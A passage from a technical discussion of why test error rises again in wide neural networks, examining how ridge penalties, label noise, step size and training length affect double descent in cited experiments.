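The risk rises with width only when the ridge penalty is fixed, and the rise begins at about $N/d = 3.5$. More noise moves that point to smaller widths, and a heavier penalty moves it to larger ones. With the best penalty, which grows roughly in proportion to $N$, the risk never rises.

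Xue and colleagues conclude that stronger regularisation makes the final ascent worse. In this example, the ridge makes the rise steeper only because it lowers the error at moderate widths. At $N/d = 10$, the network with the fixed ridge still has a lower risk than the one without it. In practice, it is better to increase the penalty with the width than to remove it or avoid wide networks.

The random features of a nonlinear network contain a built-in penalty that does not fade with width. With a fixed explicit ridge, the total penalty therefore falls towards that built-in level instead of towards zero, as it does in this model. The fall is harmful only below the critical label signal-to-noise ratio, where the built-in penalty is too light. Even then, widening the network also brings the usual gain from averaging out the first layer. Both effects change the error by an amount of order $1/N$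 at large width, so in theory the error can rise there when labels are noisy and the fixed ridge is sizeable, but it need not.

The experiments agree with this account in several ways. The rise appeared at lower noise levels when the penalty was stronger, and went away with more data, which lowers $\kappa$. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that the error of convolutional networks falls steadily with size when the penalty is tuned, which fits the account. But the direct test would be to tune the penalty at each width, and Xue and colleagues did not do this.

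Two of their results need another explanation. The first is the late rise on MNIST, which seems to occur even without a weight penalty if the labels are noisy enough. In the linear model without a penalty, the risk is flat beyond $N = d$. The fixed training schedule is a plausible cause of the rise. Each network trained for 200 epochs with the same sequence of step sizes. By the calculation at the start of this section, wider networks change their predictions faster, so training may have ended before the narrower ones fit all the wrong labels. If so, tuning the stopping time at each width should remove the rise.

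The second result is that the late rise depended on the kind of noise. It appeared when Xue and colleagues relabelled 40% of CIFAR-10 images within confusable pairs, such as cats as dogs, but not when they shuffled 40% of the labels at random. The theory treats noise as independent of the input, and such noise tends to cancel between samples. A network can learn systematic mistakes as though they were part of the target, because they don't cancel. Real labelling errors are often systematic, so the theory may underestimate how much they harm wide networks.

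Xue and colleagues proved that, in a three-layer linear model, dropping weights at random and training only the remaining fraction $\alpha$ is equivalent to dividing the ridge penalty by $\alpha$. In residual networks with half the labels shuffled, however, the best fraction gave a lower test loss than the best penalty, so ridge strength alone does not fully explain the effect of dropping weights at random in a trained network.

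### A rise that a larger step removes

Kim and colleagues added no label noise, but they also saw the test error rise again beyond about 1,000 units. They suspected that the widest networks had not trained long enough, so they retrained one with 5,000 units. The third column, added here, measures the total amount of training.

| Step size | Epochs | Step size × epochs | Training loss | Test loss |
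|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4,000 | 4 | 0.000 | 0.523 |
| 0.001 | 40,000 | 40 | 0.000 | 0.515 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.000 | 0.497 |
| 0.01 | 4,000 | 40 | 0.000 | 0.048 |

The larger step size restored the second descent. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the slow convergence of gradient descent, which continues to improve the solution after the training loss reaches zero, but only logarithmically.

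The table shows that undertraining cannot explain the rise. When steps are small, the path of gradient descent depends only on the step size multiplied by the number of steps, so this product measures the amount of training. The second and fourth rows have the same product, yet their test losses differ more than tenfold. The third row has two and a half times the product of the fourth, and its test loss is still far higher, so the step size itself must matter.

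Only the smaller step may have led to lazy training. A large step makes a very wide network overshoot, and the weights may then have to move a long way before training settles. This would change the features and could also erase much of the random function the network computed before training. Images of the learned features partly support this explanation, since they show clear structure at the larger step size and much less at the smaller one. However, the table has only one run for each setting, and measuring how far the first-layer weights moved at each step size would be a more direct test.

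Kim and colleagues also froze the first layer of networks with 4,000 to 8,000 units and trained only the output weights. These networks fitted the training data perfectly but had very large test errors, which they attribute to the lack of learned features. Random features theory predicts large errors here for two other reasons. First, with 4,000 training images, the tested widths start exactly at the threshold $N = n$ and reach only twice that. Second, the initial weights were random, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first layer and 0.1 in the output layer. For pixel values between zero and one, a rough calculation puts the untrained network's outputs at about 6 with tanh units and over 20 with ReLU units, while the correct outputs are zeros and ones. Training cancels this random function at the training images but only partly elsewhere. A fair test of random features would start the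 output weights at zero and extend to much larger widths.

Better evidence for feature learning comes from a simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which the target was a network with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of five units. They fitted it with networks of the same depth and averaged the results over five datasets. With 500 samples, networks with 1,000 units per layer had a test error of 0.21, compared with 0.08 for networks with ten. The correlation between the strongest direction in the fitted network's first-layer weights and that in the target's was 0.16 for the wide networks and 0.60 for the narrow ones. With 50,000 samples, both widths had a correlation of 0.88 and a test error of 0.01.

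The best width therefore depended on whether there was enough data for the wide network to find the few directions that mattered, much as in the quadratic theory. Kim and colleagues also report that wide networks are more sensitive to step size than narrow ones, so part of the gap at 500 samples may come from the choice of step size.
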